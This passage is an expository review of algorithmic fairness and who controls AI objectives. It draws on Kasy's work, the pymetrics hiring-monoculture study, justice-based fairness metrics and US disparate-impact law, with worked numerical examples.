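However, the values that explain a policy may not be anyone's actual values. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) give two reasons. Officials may have been wrong about who would benefit, or they may have used a characteristic that the analyst left out, so that racial bias, for instance, shows up as a preference about income. Sometimes there is also no single policymaker, because several parties negotiated the ranking.

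VoxDev's account suggests that civil society groups could carry out such audits without the policymakers' permission, but they would still need evidence of how much different people benefit. For a public programme, a published trial may provide it. For a private firm, the evidence is usually in the firm's own records, so whoever controls those records can prevent others from checking what the firm values.

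### Data, computing power, expertise and energy

Kasy developed the question of control into a 2025 book, *The Means of Prediction: How AI Really Works (and Who Benefits)*, whose title alludes to Karl Marx's "means of production". *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) summarises and extends the book's argument. Kasy defines AI as the construction of systems that maximise some measurable reward, and thinks most controversies about it are about which reward to maximise. Some companies, for example, screen out job applicants who seem likely to join a union, and more accurate predictions would make this worse for the applicants. Kasy argues that the people who control the inputs AI needs (data, computing power, expertise and energy) choose such objectives.

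Few organisations can afford these inputs on a large scale. Kasy cites research by Google DeepMind on how the errors of language models shrink with more data and larger models. The part of the error due to limited data is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28, so halving it takes about twelve times as much data. The part due to limited model size is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 0.34, so halving it takes a model nearly eight times as large.

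The argument fits language models better than it fits bail or hiring. Kasy accepts that data about individuals is the most important input in the most contested uses of AI. A court's risk score needs little computing power or energy. Data helps a court or an employer to predict, but it doesn't entitle them to act on the prediction. Long before they had software, courts could detain people because the law allowed it, and employers could turn people away because they owned the jobs.

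Kasy may therefore have described a problem with corporate power in general rather than with AI. Firms also need data, expertise and energy to make shoes, and nobody proposes a public vote on their design. One answer is that shoppers who dislike a shoe can buy another, whereas a rejected applicant isn't a customer and can't respond by buying elsewhere. Kasy gives another answer in an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a New York research centre on inequality, comparing AI companies to the English landowners who enclosed common land. The companies train language models on writing that other people put online. That may give those writers a claim against the companies, but it does little for someone whom a bank or an employer has turned down. Kasy's argument about personal data is more relevant to rejected applicants.

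### Why withholding data changes so little

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people extensive control over their personal data, including rights to withhold it or have it deleted. Kasy argues that such individual rights cannot change what AI systems do, because the systems learn patterns across many people.

Suppose an employer estimates m(x) for applicants with a certain degree from the records of 1,000 earlier workers, who brought in 900 a week on average. If one who brought in 500 has her record deleted, the estimate rises to about 900.40, and the employer treats every future applicant exactly as before. It can even use the estimate to assess her if she applies again, since it needs only her degree and other people's records. The same is true of Lakisha, who loses a promotion because of what other employees with similar features have done.

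Strong privacy protection does not change this. Differential privacy guarantees that nobody who sees the results of an analysis can tell with any confidence whether it included a particular person's data. The analyst adds randomness to hide individuals but can still learn patterns in the data. Kasy imagines a health insurer that uses medical records, protected in this way, to learn how to predict a disease from publicly available features. Each person can share their record safely, but once the insurer has learned the pattern, it refuses to cover anyone likely to have the disease, including people who never shared anything. Economists call such effects on other people data externalities.

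People can also be worse off for refusing. Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with people who stay, and an applicant who declines an employer's assessment will probably not get the job.

A large group acting together could affect the estimates, but withdrawing its data might hurt its own members. If a model has few records from a group, it may predict less accurately for that group, and an employer may then reject more of its productive members. The threat of withdrawal would be useful mainly for bargaining, which is closer to Kasy's aim of having people decide collectively what a system is for.

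### Giving a say to the people affected

In the Stone Center interview, Kasy proposes that the law first require anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective. The people the system affects should then share control of that objective. This could happen within a workplace, a school or a police department as well as nationally. Kasy discusses two ways to share control. Under sortition, a random sample of those affected meets regularly, hears evidence and decides, much like a jury. Under liquid democracy, everyone may vote on every issue or hand their vote to someone else, who may pass it on again.

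Kasy cites Ireland as a precedent for sortition. Randomly selected citizens there debated marriage equality and abortion and recommended more liberal laws, whereas Kasy suggests that councils might make binding decisions about objectives. A national debate about abortion also attracts far more attention than one about a firm's prediction target would.

Deciding who counts as affected is difficult, and whoever decides can in effect choose the objective. Suppose the employer's 200 applicants, of whom 90 are productive, vote on whether to replace selection by productivity with a lottery for the same 90 jobs. If they all know how productive they are and vote in their own interest, the lottery wins by 110 to 90. If the firm's 60 existing employees can vote too, and prefer productive colleagues, the lottery loses by 150 to 110.

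In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply the mathematical theory of voting to AI development. They identify many decisions in which people could have a say, including whether to build a system at all, which data and labels to use, and which objective to train it on. They accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight in some decisions than in others, and propose to set the weights democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. But someone must also choose who sits on that council, so the procedure eventually has to rely on an existing authority, such as a legislature.

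A majority might also choose merit. If the employees in Kasy's promotion example voted, those who would have to cover for absent managers might well support the company's criterion, and they might outnumber the carers.

Kasy can accept such a result. According to *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao's (2026) review of the book, Kasy defends democratic control partly because it should lead to better objectives and partly because people ought to have a say in decisions that affect them. On the second ground, a vote for productivity is as legitimate as a vote against it. If the people affected had chosen productivity after an open debate, error-rate balance would check whether the employer was applying their standard consistently, and the objection that the metric merely adopts the employer's own norm would be much weaker.

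Letting the public choose the objective would not fully answer the objection that merit-based metrics legitimise the decision-maker's norms, because majorities can be unjust. In a town where most customers avoid Black sales staff, residents could vote to let shops hire by expected sales. Black applicants would then need rights that a majority cannot remove, and courts to enforce them.

Tao also points out that knowing a system's objective may not be enough to understand what it does, because a complex model can rely on misleading correlations that are not apparent from the objective. A company could truthfully disclose that its software predicts sales without anyone realising that it marks down people with care duties. Disclosure would therefore have to cover tests of the system's behaviour as well as its stated aim.

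Tao also points out that Kasy has mostly written about systems that make predictions within a defined decision problem. Generative systems can produce personalised misinformation and persuasive political messages, and so influence the citizens who are supposed to control them. Tao does not estimate how large this influence is. If it is substantial, a council that deliberates in person and hears from opposing sides may be better protected than an online system of delegated votes.

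### Public agencies and firms

The case for a new democratic body also depends on who is deciding, since a public agency already answers to voters, at least indirectly. When an agency aims to reduce inequality, as in the cases that Bynum and colleagues study, measuring how well it meets its own objective also measures what it does for the people it serves.

However, elections give voters only loose control over any particular objective. *Who Should Get Money?*, a study that elicited welfare weights from the American public, finds that these weights favour the poor more than the weights implied by the country's taxes and transfers. People may answer surveys more generously than they vote, but policy may also not reflect what most of them want. Some of the people most affected by an objective have no vote. One of Kasy's examples is the software that American immigration authorities use to decide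 where to carry out deportation raids.

Private firms do not answer to voters in this way, but a rejected applicant can usually apply to another firm. A single firm with an unusual idea of merit therefore does limited harm if others nearby disagree with it. Decision subjects have the strongest case for a say in the objective when they cannot go elsewhere, as with a defendant who cannot choose a different court. Where competition makes it costly for one firm to change its objective alone, a rule for the whole industry could work better than a council at a single employer.

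But applying elsewhere is much less useful if every employer relies on the same idea of merit.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Many employers buy their screening software from the same few companies. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from one of these companies, pymetrics. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

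Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a position, pymetrics compares at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role, who serve as examples of success, with random people from its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. It does not recommend about 42% of applications, and a human recruiter is unlikely to look at those further.

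Merit here means playing the games as the current staff do. Existing norms therefore enter the prediction target very directly, although pymetrics tries to remove racial and gender bias from each model. The employer influences the target mainly by choosing which staff to use as examples, while pymetrics chooses the games, the contrast group and the method. Applicants choose none of these, and pymetrics reuses their results for 330 days if they apply for another position.

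The vendor's role also affects what an audit finds, because pooling results across employers can hide disparities in individual positions. American regulators treat it as a warning sign when a racial group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. These figures cover only applicants who reported their race.

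Bommasani and colleagues also examined how often the same person was rejected for every position they applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If each application had an independent 42% chance of failing, these figures would be about 3% and less than 0.02%. The study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed figures. In a few cases, this happened because companies used the same model, as 42 models were in use at more than one company.

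Some people would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer assessed them separately. Suppose half of applicants have a 20% chance of rejection each time and the other half have a 64% chance, because they are less suitable for these jobs. The average is still 42%, but about 8% of people who apply to four positions will be rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were, so they could not say how much of the pattern was due to the shared vendor.

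They compared it with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be similarly appealing to each employer, so there was less reason for the same fictional people to keep failing, and the comparison is only suggestive.

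The researchers then had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Of the 939 people for whom this worked, the least successful passed 52 models. When the researchers simulated a more realistic choice of positions, people had to apply to 25 to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

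### One algorithm or many

Critics call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) object to it even when the shared algorithm is accurate. They draw on a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society in which warriors receive all the wealth and esteem, and a test at sixteen decides who becomes one. Warriors' children do better on the test because they have had better food and training. Even if the society gave every child the same upbringing, a talented writer with poor aim would still have no way to succeed.

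The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls such a test a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and on how strictly it excludes those who fail. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck can deny people equal opportunity even if the test is well justified. They want a variety of routes to success, of values, and of authorities that decide those values. Under this pluralism, many decision-makers would choose different objectives, rather than a single council choosing the right one.

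Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the critics exaggerate. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed however employers choose. A candidate rejected by one firm may also still be hired by another. Suppose two firms each have one job and both rank three candidates in the order A, B, C. The first firm hires A, and the second then hires B. If the shared ranking is equally likely to be any of the six possible orders, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job. If each firm instead has its own random ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and each candidate misses out in 12 of them, again one in three.

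This answers the claim that a shared algorithm must leave more people without work. It does not fully answer the complaint of people whom the pymetrics games assess badly, since they might have done well on a different test. But other people would have missed out under that test, and Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect a fairer result. They also reply to the argument that many algorithms give more people a chance. Equal chances may be fair when people have equal claims to a job, but Hedden and Raghavan think better-qualified applicants have stronger claims. That reply depends on an agreed idea of merit, and pluralists doubt that there is one.

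Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that firms using separate algorithms may together hire better people than they would with a single algorithm of the same quality. Separate algorithms make different mistakes, so one firm may hire a good candidate whom another overlooks. A shared system could recover this advantage by averaging many algorithms, although it is unclear whether that would be practical. Someone would still have to decide which algorithms to include and how much each should count.

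A shared vendor could still make democratic control easier. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when all outcomes depend on one algorithm. Similarly, a council or regulator that wanted employers to stop judging applicants by their resemblance to current staff would need to change only one vendor's method, not negotiate with 156 employers. Until such a body exists, pymetrics and its clients will keep setting the standard for millions of applicants.

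## Fairness metrics that use a different standard of merit

The pymetrics models score applicants by how closely they resemble an employer's current staff, but an auditor can use a different standard. The auditor could compare applicants with the same work experience, or with the same results in a test of the skills the job requires, and check whether both groups had the same chance of a recommendation. This is the main technical reply to Kasy and Abebe. Most fairness metrics compare people who are alike on some measure, and mathematically that measure does not have to be the decision-maker's objective.

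### Four choices behind every metric

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) turns this reply into a procedure for building metrics. The designer first defines the benefit, Y, which measures how much good or harm a decision does to the person it concerns. For a loan, the designer assigns a number to how well off people are in each of four cases: they get the loan and repay it, they get it and default, the bank refuses them but they would have repaid, or the bank refuses them and they would have defaulted. The designer then chooses the groups to compare, such as women and men. Baumann and colleagues want group membership to be a plausible direct or indirect cause of inequality, so that designers do not mistake a chance correlation for an injustice.

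Next comes the *claim differentiator*, J. This is the feature, such as need, effort or merit, that gives people different moral claims to the benefit, so people with the same J have equal claims. Finally, the designer picks a *pattern of justice*, which is a rule for distributing the benefit among people with equal claims. If the pattern is equality, the metric is

E[Y | J = j, A = 0] = E[Y | J = j, A = 1], for every relevant value j.

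Other patterns allow some inequality. Maximin makes the worse-off group as well off as possible, prioritarianism gives extra weight to that group's benefit, and sufficientarianism requires only that each group reach some minimum.

The standard metrics all use equality as the pattern and differ in the other choices. If everyone has an equal claim and the benefit is the decision itself, there is no J and Y is W, so the formula becomes demographic parity. The size of the benefit doesn't matter if it is the same for everyone. If a job is worth 500 a week to every applicant, the gap in average benefit is 500 times the gap in hiring rates, so one gap is zero whenever the other is.

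| Claim differentiator J | People with equal claims | What the benefit depends on | Resulting metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | The decision, W | Demographic parity |
| M, all values | People with equal merit | The decision, W | Error-rate balance |
| M, but only M = 1 counts | Productive applicants | The decision, W | Equal opportunity |
| W, but only W = 1 counts | Everyone selected | Merit, M | Predictive parity |

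Written this way, predictive parity looks strange as a standard of fairness to applicants. Under it, the people hired have equal claims because the employer hired them, and their claim is to being productive. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) concludes that such a metric is appropriate only if M benefits the people concerned and everyone who receives the same decision equally deserves that benefit. The first condition makes some sense for loans, since a borrower is usually better off repaying than defaulting. It makes little sense for a worker on a fixed wage, whose productivity benefits the employer.

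Baumann and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind equal opportunity in lending. The metric assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who would repay it, and that people who would default have no claim, so what happens to them does not count. It also assumes that approval rates among people who would repay should be equal across the two groups, even if equalising them leaves both groups worse off. A bank that adopts the metric accepts these assumptions, knowingly or not.

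### Judging the same decisions by savings and by need

Suppose a health insurer offers extra nursing care to some of its members. Two groups have 100 members each, and 50 people in each group need the care. In group 0, enrolling 40 particular people out of those 50 would save the insurer money by preventing expensive hospital stays. In group 1, enrolling only 20 of the 50 would save it money, because members of this group have less access to hospitals and so cost the insurer less when they are ill. The insurer can predict all this perfectly and enrols exactly those 60 people.

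| People compared | Enrolled from group 0 | Enrolled from group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would save the insurer money | 40 of 40 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Would not save it money | 0 of 60 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Need the care | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Do not need the care | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

The insurer treats people with equal claims equally if J is savings, but it fails badly if J is need, since a person who needs care is twice as likely to get it in group 0. The formula is the same in both cases. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly compared Black and white patients who were equally ill instead of equally expensive.

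A profit-maximiser with perfect information is therefore guaranteed to pass error-rate balance only when J is the same as M. This insurer predicts perfectly and has no prejudice against either group, but it fails when the auditor compares people by need. An auditor can thus use a metric of this form to detect an unjust objective.

The pattern of justice determines what the insurer must do about the failure. Suppose the insurer gains 1,000 from each enrolment that saves money and loses 1,500 on any other enrolment of a person in need. Suppose also that it complies with each rule in the most profitable way.

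| Rule for people in need | Enrolled from group 0 / group 1 | Insurer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 / 20 | 60,000 |
| Equal rates in both groups | 20 / 20 | 40,000 |
| At least 60% in each group | 40 / 30 | 45,000 |
| Maximin | 50 / 50 | 0 |

Under equal rates, the insurer withdraws care from 20 people in group 0 and gives none to group 1. Philosophers call this "levelling down" and often cite it as a reason to reject strict equality. A 60% minimum helps ten more people in group 1 and costs the insurer less. Maximin helps everyone in need but uses up the entire gain, because the rule as stated does not include the insurer's costs.

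The choice of benefit can matter as much as the pattern. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug that sometimes has severe side effects. They count a year of untreated illness as a loss of 0.4 healthy years, treatment without side effects as no loss, and treatment with side effects as a loss of 0.8. A patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p expects to lose 0.8(1 − p) with the drug, which is less than 0.4 only if p is above one half. Suppose doctors treat exactly those patients, and a minority group has a lower treatment rate as a result. To raise that rate, doctors would have to treat patients with a p of, say, 0.4, who expect to lose 0.48 with the drug and 0.4 without it. This would be progress by the standard of demographic parity, because that metric is based on the assumption that selection is equally good for everyone.

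### What people can answer for

Need is a natural choice of J for health care, but much less so for promotions or university places. Another choice, drawn from theories of equality of opportunity, is whatever people can fairly be held accountable for.

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Loi and colleagues, 2018) divides a person's features into "accountable" ones that can justify unequal treatment, such as job-related education, and morally irrelevant ones, such as race. Let d be what someone should receive based on their accountable features alone, and a what they actually receive. The advantage the decision gives them is a − d. Equality of opportunity then requires that people with the same d have the same prospects of an advantage, whatever their irrelevant features.

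If a is the decision and d is M, this condition is error-rate balance. Anyone who defends error-rate balance as equality of opportunity therefore assumes that people with equal M deserve the same treatment. Heidari and colleagues warn that the recorded M may reflect the effects of past injustice, and they want users to investigate the assumption before relying on the metric. If d is instead the same for everyone, the condition becomes demographic parity.

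Even people who agree that education is an accountable feature may disagree about how to compare people's education. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. A standard based on Rawls gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. The economist John Roemer argued that people's effort depends partly on their circumstances, so we should compare each person with others in the same circumstances. By his standard, Alice and Ben should have the same prospects because each has the most education among people of their gender. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice despite having the same education.

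In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) doubt that anyone can separate effort from circumstances. They describe a child from a circus family who has a talent for acrobatics and practises hard. The family responds with more coaching, which leads the child to practise even more. The resulting skill is due to both luck and effort, and no one can calculate how much is due to each. Roemer's ranking avoids this problem, but an employer with one vacancy cannot use it to choose between Alice and Ben.

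Arif Khan and colleagues prefer to think of a spectrum, from a formal end where decision-makers reward the qualifications people have now to a substantive end where they use each decision to give people a fair chance to develop qualifications. The formal end has a well-known weakness that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls "discrimination laundering". If an investment bank gives women smaller portfolios and slower promotions, they will have less experience when a senior post opens. The bank can then choose the most experienced candidate without discriminating again, and the effects of its earlier discrimination will look like a difference in qualifications.

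A compromise is possible for some jobs. Arif Khan and colleagues imagine a law firm that needs certified paralegals and is willing to train them further. It shortlists every certified applicant and draws lots to decide whom to interview. In Baumann and colleagues' terms, the firm has made certification its J and no longer treats further qualifications as giving an applicant a stronger claim. It still gets people who can do the work. An employer that needs the best surgeon available could not accept this arrangement as easily.

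### When groups should have equal rates

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, has no J, so its supporters need a reason to ignore differences in recorded merit. Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues proposed one in 2016, and *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) restates and extends it. Friedler and colleagues contrasted two assumptions about data. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that CVs and test scores are a good guide to people's abilities, so a gap between groups in the records reflects a real gap. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same abilities, so a gap in the records must come from faulty measurement. Demographic parity corrects for the faulty measurement if the second assumption is true, but introduces an error if the first is true.

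Hertweck and colleagues object that "equal" could refer to people's potential at birth or to their abilities now. Unequal schools can turn equal potential into unequal ability, an effect they call "life's bias". They borrow an example from Reuben Binns in which women have worse records of repaying loans than men. The records may be misleading because lenders were more lenient when men paid late. They may instead be accurate but reflect an unjust society, because more women are raising children alone and have less money to repay with. Someone who asked only whether to trust the data would treat these cases differently, although women are not responsible for the gap in either.

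This suggests a broader rule, that a decision-maker should equalise selection rates if and only if the groups have equal potential and the gap between them comes from faulty measurement or injustice. The employer that hired 60 people from one group and 30 from the other would then have to equalise its hiring rates if unjust schools had caused the difference in productivity. Hertweck and colleagues consider this rule plausible but find counterexamples to both the "if" and the "only if".

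In one example, poor mothers from a disadvantaged group live near polluting factories, so their babies are more likely to develop a painful and life-shortening disorder. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes migraines. Doctors can predict the disorder perfectly, and they treat all and only the mothers whose babies would otherwise develop it. The disadvantaged group gets more treatment, as it should. This difference is due to injustice, yet equal treatment rates would mean either leaving some babies to develop the disorder or giving some mothers migraines for no benefit.

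In the other counterexample, rescue drones search for people after a flood. A drone is more likely to save someone in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a system that maximises the number of rescues gives city residents a chance of survival perhaps ten times that of suburban residents. If one group lives mostly in the suburbs by choice, the gap between groups reflects no injustice. Hertweck and colleagues still think more equal chances would be fairer, though they accept a compromise between equality and the number of lives saved. They regard this example as less conclusive than the one about the disorder.

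Need explains both cases better than the history of the gap does. Everyone in the flood has the same need for rescue and so an equal claim to it, whereas only some patients need the therapy. Hiring resembles the flood in one respect, because both productive and unproductive applicants would benefit from the job. Mulligan and his critics disagree about whether these applicants have equal claims to it, and the history of the schools alone is not enough to settle the question.

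### Accurate predictions and just rules

All these approaches build a moral standard into the test of an algorithm. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) proposes separating the two. A prediction should be as accurate as possible, and its errors should not depend systematically on who the person is. Justice is a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions, and that rule can follow one of four principles: equality, desert, need or efficiency.

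The same prediction can therefore serve opposite rules. Suppose a university department predicts each researcher's h-index, a measure of how often others cite their work. It might offer job interviews on the basis of desert, to the 10% of applicants with the highest predictions, and places on a career support programme on the basis of need, to the 10% of its staff with the lowest. Distorting the predictions to make them fairer would only make both rules work less well.

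The separation has a limit, since the rule determines what to predict. An insurer that decides to allocate care by need has no use for an accurate prediction of savings. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* accordingly has the institution choose a principle of justice before it chooses the variable to predict. A technician who is told to predict a given target accurately is therefore working with values that someone else has already chosen.

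The proposal also offers no theory of which principle is right. It describes the choice as the result of bargaining between the institution, politicians, candidates and the public, in which the outcome depends on who has the most power, although a good argument may sometimes win. This is probably realistic, but a critic of the decision-maker's power is already objecting that power settles the choice.

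### Estimating the decision people deserved

The most recent proposal, published in March 2026, is an attempt to recover a fair standard from unfair data. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) defines the "desert decision" as the one a person should have received given their actions, efforts or abilities. This decision is missing from the data, which record only what employers or banks actually did. Where they discriminated, a model is trained to imitate the wrong decisions, even under a fairness constraint.

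The method estimates how likely people with given features are to deserve a favourable decision. It also estimates how often the actual decision differed from the deserved one. It needs three main assumptions:

1. Once all relevant features are known, group membership makes no difference to what a person deserves.
2. Mistakes go in one direction only. Employers sometimes reject deserving members of the disadvantaged group and accept undeserving members of the advantaged group, but never the reverse.
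3. The data include a feature, such as the quality of a résumé, that affects what people deserve but not how often employers depart from it.

Let τ be the share of people who deserve an interview. If employers reject a share α of deserving applicants from the disadvantaged group and accept a share β of undeserving applicants from the advantaged group, the interview rates are

τ(1 − α) in the disadvantaged group, and τ + (1 − τ)β in the advantaged group.

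Suppose 20% of applicants with weak résumés and 50% of those with strong résumés deserve an interview, and suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.1. An analyst who knows none of these numbers would see the following interview rates.

| | Weak résumé | Strong résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 12% | 30% |
| Advantaged group | 28% | 55% |

Discrimination has lowered both rates in the top row by the same proportion, so the analyst can infer from their ratio, 30 to 12, that applicants with strong résumés are 2.5 times as likely to deserve an interview. Favouritism has lowered both rejection rates in the advantaged group (72% and 45%) by the same proportion, so applicants with weak résumés are 1.6 times as likely *not* to deserve one. Only the original figures, 20% for weak résumés and 50% for strong ones, satisfy both conditions.

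The answer is sensitive to the third assumption. If employers rejected 50% of deserving disadvantaged applicants with strong résumés, but still 40% of those with weak ones, the 30% in the table would fall to 25%. The method would then estimate the deserving shares at 26% and 54%. Zhang and colleagues provide formulas for how much such violations change the result, but the analyst has to decide how large a violation is plausible.

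Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of all decisions differed from the deserved one. Their assumptions imply a figure of about half the 3.2-point gap when each kind of name appears on half the résumés, so this total adds little to the original finding. The more informative result is that nearly all of the unfairness came from discrimination against Black-sounding names, not favouritism towards white-sounding ones, and much of it was in applications for sales representative jobs.

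The method can expose staff who depart from an employer's standard, but despite its use of the word "desert", it does not test the standard itself. In the example Zhang and colleagues use to explain it, a bank scores applicants by a rule set in advance, and the deserved decision is whatever that rule would produce if staff applied it without regard to race or gender. If a company marked down everyone with care duties, whatever their race, and care duties were among the recorded features, the method would attribute the lower scores to what those people deserve. Zhang and colleagues accept that their first assumption cannot identify desert alone, since a coin toss would satisfy it too. They also allow a version in which the disadvantaged group deserves extra support, but the decision-maker specifies how much.

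### What another standard costs

A decision-maker that adopts a different standard usually does less well by its own. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) estimates the loss for a simplified bank, using data on German borrowers. The bank earns 10% interest on each loan and loses the whole amount if the borrower defaults, so it makes a profit on average only from applicants who are at least 91% likely to repay. The paper supposes that representatives of the borrowers have settled the moral choices. They value a loan at 10 for someone who repays and −5 for someone who defaults, and a refusal at −1 for someone who would have repaid. They compare only the women and men who would repay, and want whichever group is worse off to do as well as possible.

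The researchers tried thousands of combinations of cutoffs for men and women and kept those where the bank could not become fairer without losing profit. Most of these would have lost the bank money. The policy with the highest fairness score would have given a loan to everyone who could repay, which in practice meant also lending to many people who could not. A few policies were profitable and still scored high on fairness, and the bank could have earned only a little more by giving up a great deal of fairness. So a modest change in policy may cost the bank little. But the J in this example is repayment, the bank's own measure of merit, and need or effort would probably fit its interests less well.

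Arif Khan and colleagues raise the same difficulty for lenders. Banks need customers who will repay in order to stay in business, and lending to people who would have repaid in better circumstances doesn't meet that need. The more a standard departs from people's actual qualifications, the less useful it is to an employer or a lender. A university has more reason to accept such a standard, because developing people's abilities is part of its purpose and students share the cost.

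An auditor can apply a different J without the firm's agreement, as long as there is data on it. The insurer's figures of 80% and 40% would be correct whether or not it had adopted need as a goal. But an insurer that selects by savings may have no reason to record need carefully.

Two of Kasy and Abebe's objections also still apply with a better J. First, the metric still compares averages between groups, so an insurer that enrolled 20 of the 50 people in need in each group would pass, although 60 people in need would go without care. Second, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues count only what people gain or lose through the decision, not how well off they are overall. If group 1 starts out poorer, a decision that gives it more than group 0 can make the two groups more equal overall and still fail a metric that requires equal gains.

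The formula does not specify J, so the main objection, that metrics adopt the decision-maker's values, becomes an objection to how people use them. The frameworks that make this explicit leave the choice of J to stakeholders, experts or a democratic process. If nobody else has the authority to choose J, an insurer can choose savings and report rates of 100% in both groups.

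## What discrimination law asks of an employer's criterion

Employers have less freedom than the insurer to pick a standard and then report success by it. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers *disparate treatment*, where an employer intentionally treats groups differently. Since 1971 courts have also read it to cover *disparate impact*, where a criterion that looks neutral excludes one group more than another without a good enough reason. A rejected applicant can therefore challenge the criterion even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

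### The power company's diploma

The doctrine began with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs it had previously given only to white employees. White candidates met these requirements far more often, and the Court pointed out that Black candidates had attended inferior segregated schools. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the company even paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school.

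The Court still ruled unanimously against the company, because nobody had studied whether the requirements were related to the work. A vice-president testified only that the company expected them to improve the overall quality of its workforce. Employees who met neither requirement were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The Court held that employers may use tests, but that a test must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract", so it must measure merit in the sense of qualification.

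Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A case now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out before arguing for a much narrower reading of them:

1. The person who complains shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
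3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

### Unequal selection rates

For the first step, federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule of thumb from their 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the same rule that Bommasani and colleagues applied to pymetrics. In *Ricci v DeStefano*, Brodin reports how many candidates passed the promotion exams that New Haven gave its firefighters in 2003.

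| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic | Black rate ÷ white rate | Hispanic rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

All four ratios are well below 0.8, but with so few candidates, one or two results can change a ratio substantially. If two more Black candidates had passed the captain's exam, their ratio would have been 0.98. Courts therefore also consider whether chance could explain a gap.

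The employer that hires 60 people from one group and 30 from the other has a ratio of 0.5, so it must explain the difference. This first step resembles demographic parity, except that a low ratio only obliges the employer to give a reason.

The complainant must also identify the practice responsible for the disparity. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court held that it was not enough to show that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white.

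### The link between criterion and job

The employer's idea of merit returns at the second step, where the usual defence is a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines recognise several kinds. One shows that scores predict important aspects of behaviour at work. Another shows that the test's content is representative of the job. The first kind needs some record of performance, such as supervisors' ratings, so it can have all the faults of a badly chosen prediction target.

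Courts scrutinise the link between an employer's test and the job, but with uneven results. Brodin (2018), in *Discriminatory Job Knowledge Tests, Police Promotions, and What Title VII Can Learn*, compares two Massachusetts cases about nearly identical multiple-choice police exams. A federal appeals court found the exam "minimally valid" for choosing sergeants and upheld it, although no one disputed that it disadvantaged minority candidates. A trial court held that Boston broke the law by using a nearly identical exam to choose lieutenants. Brodin, who litigated against such exams in the 1970s, thinks they mostly measure the ability to memorise a manual.

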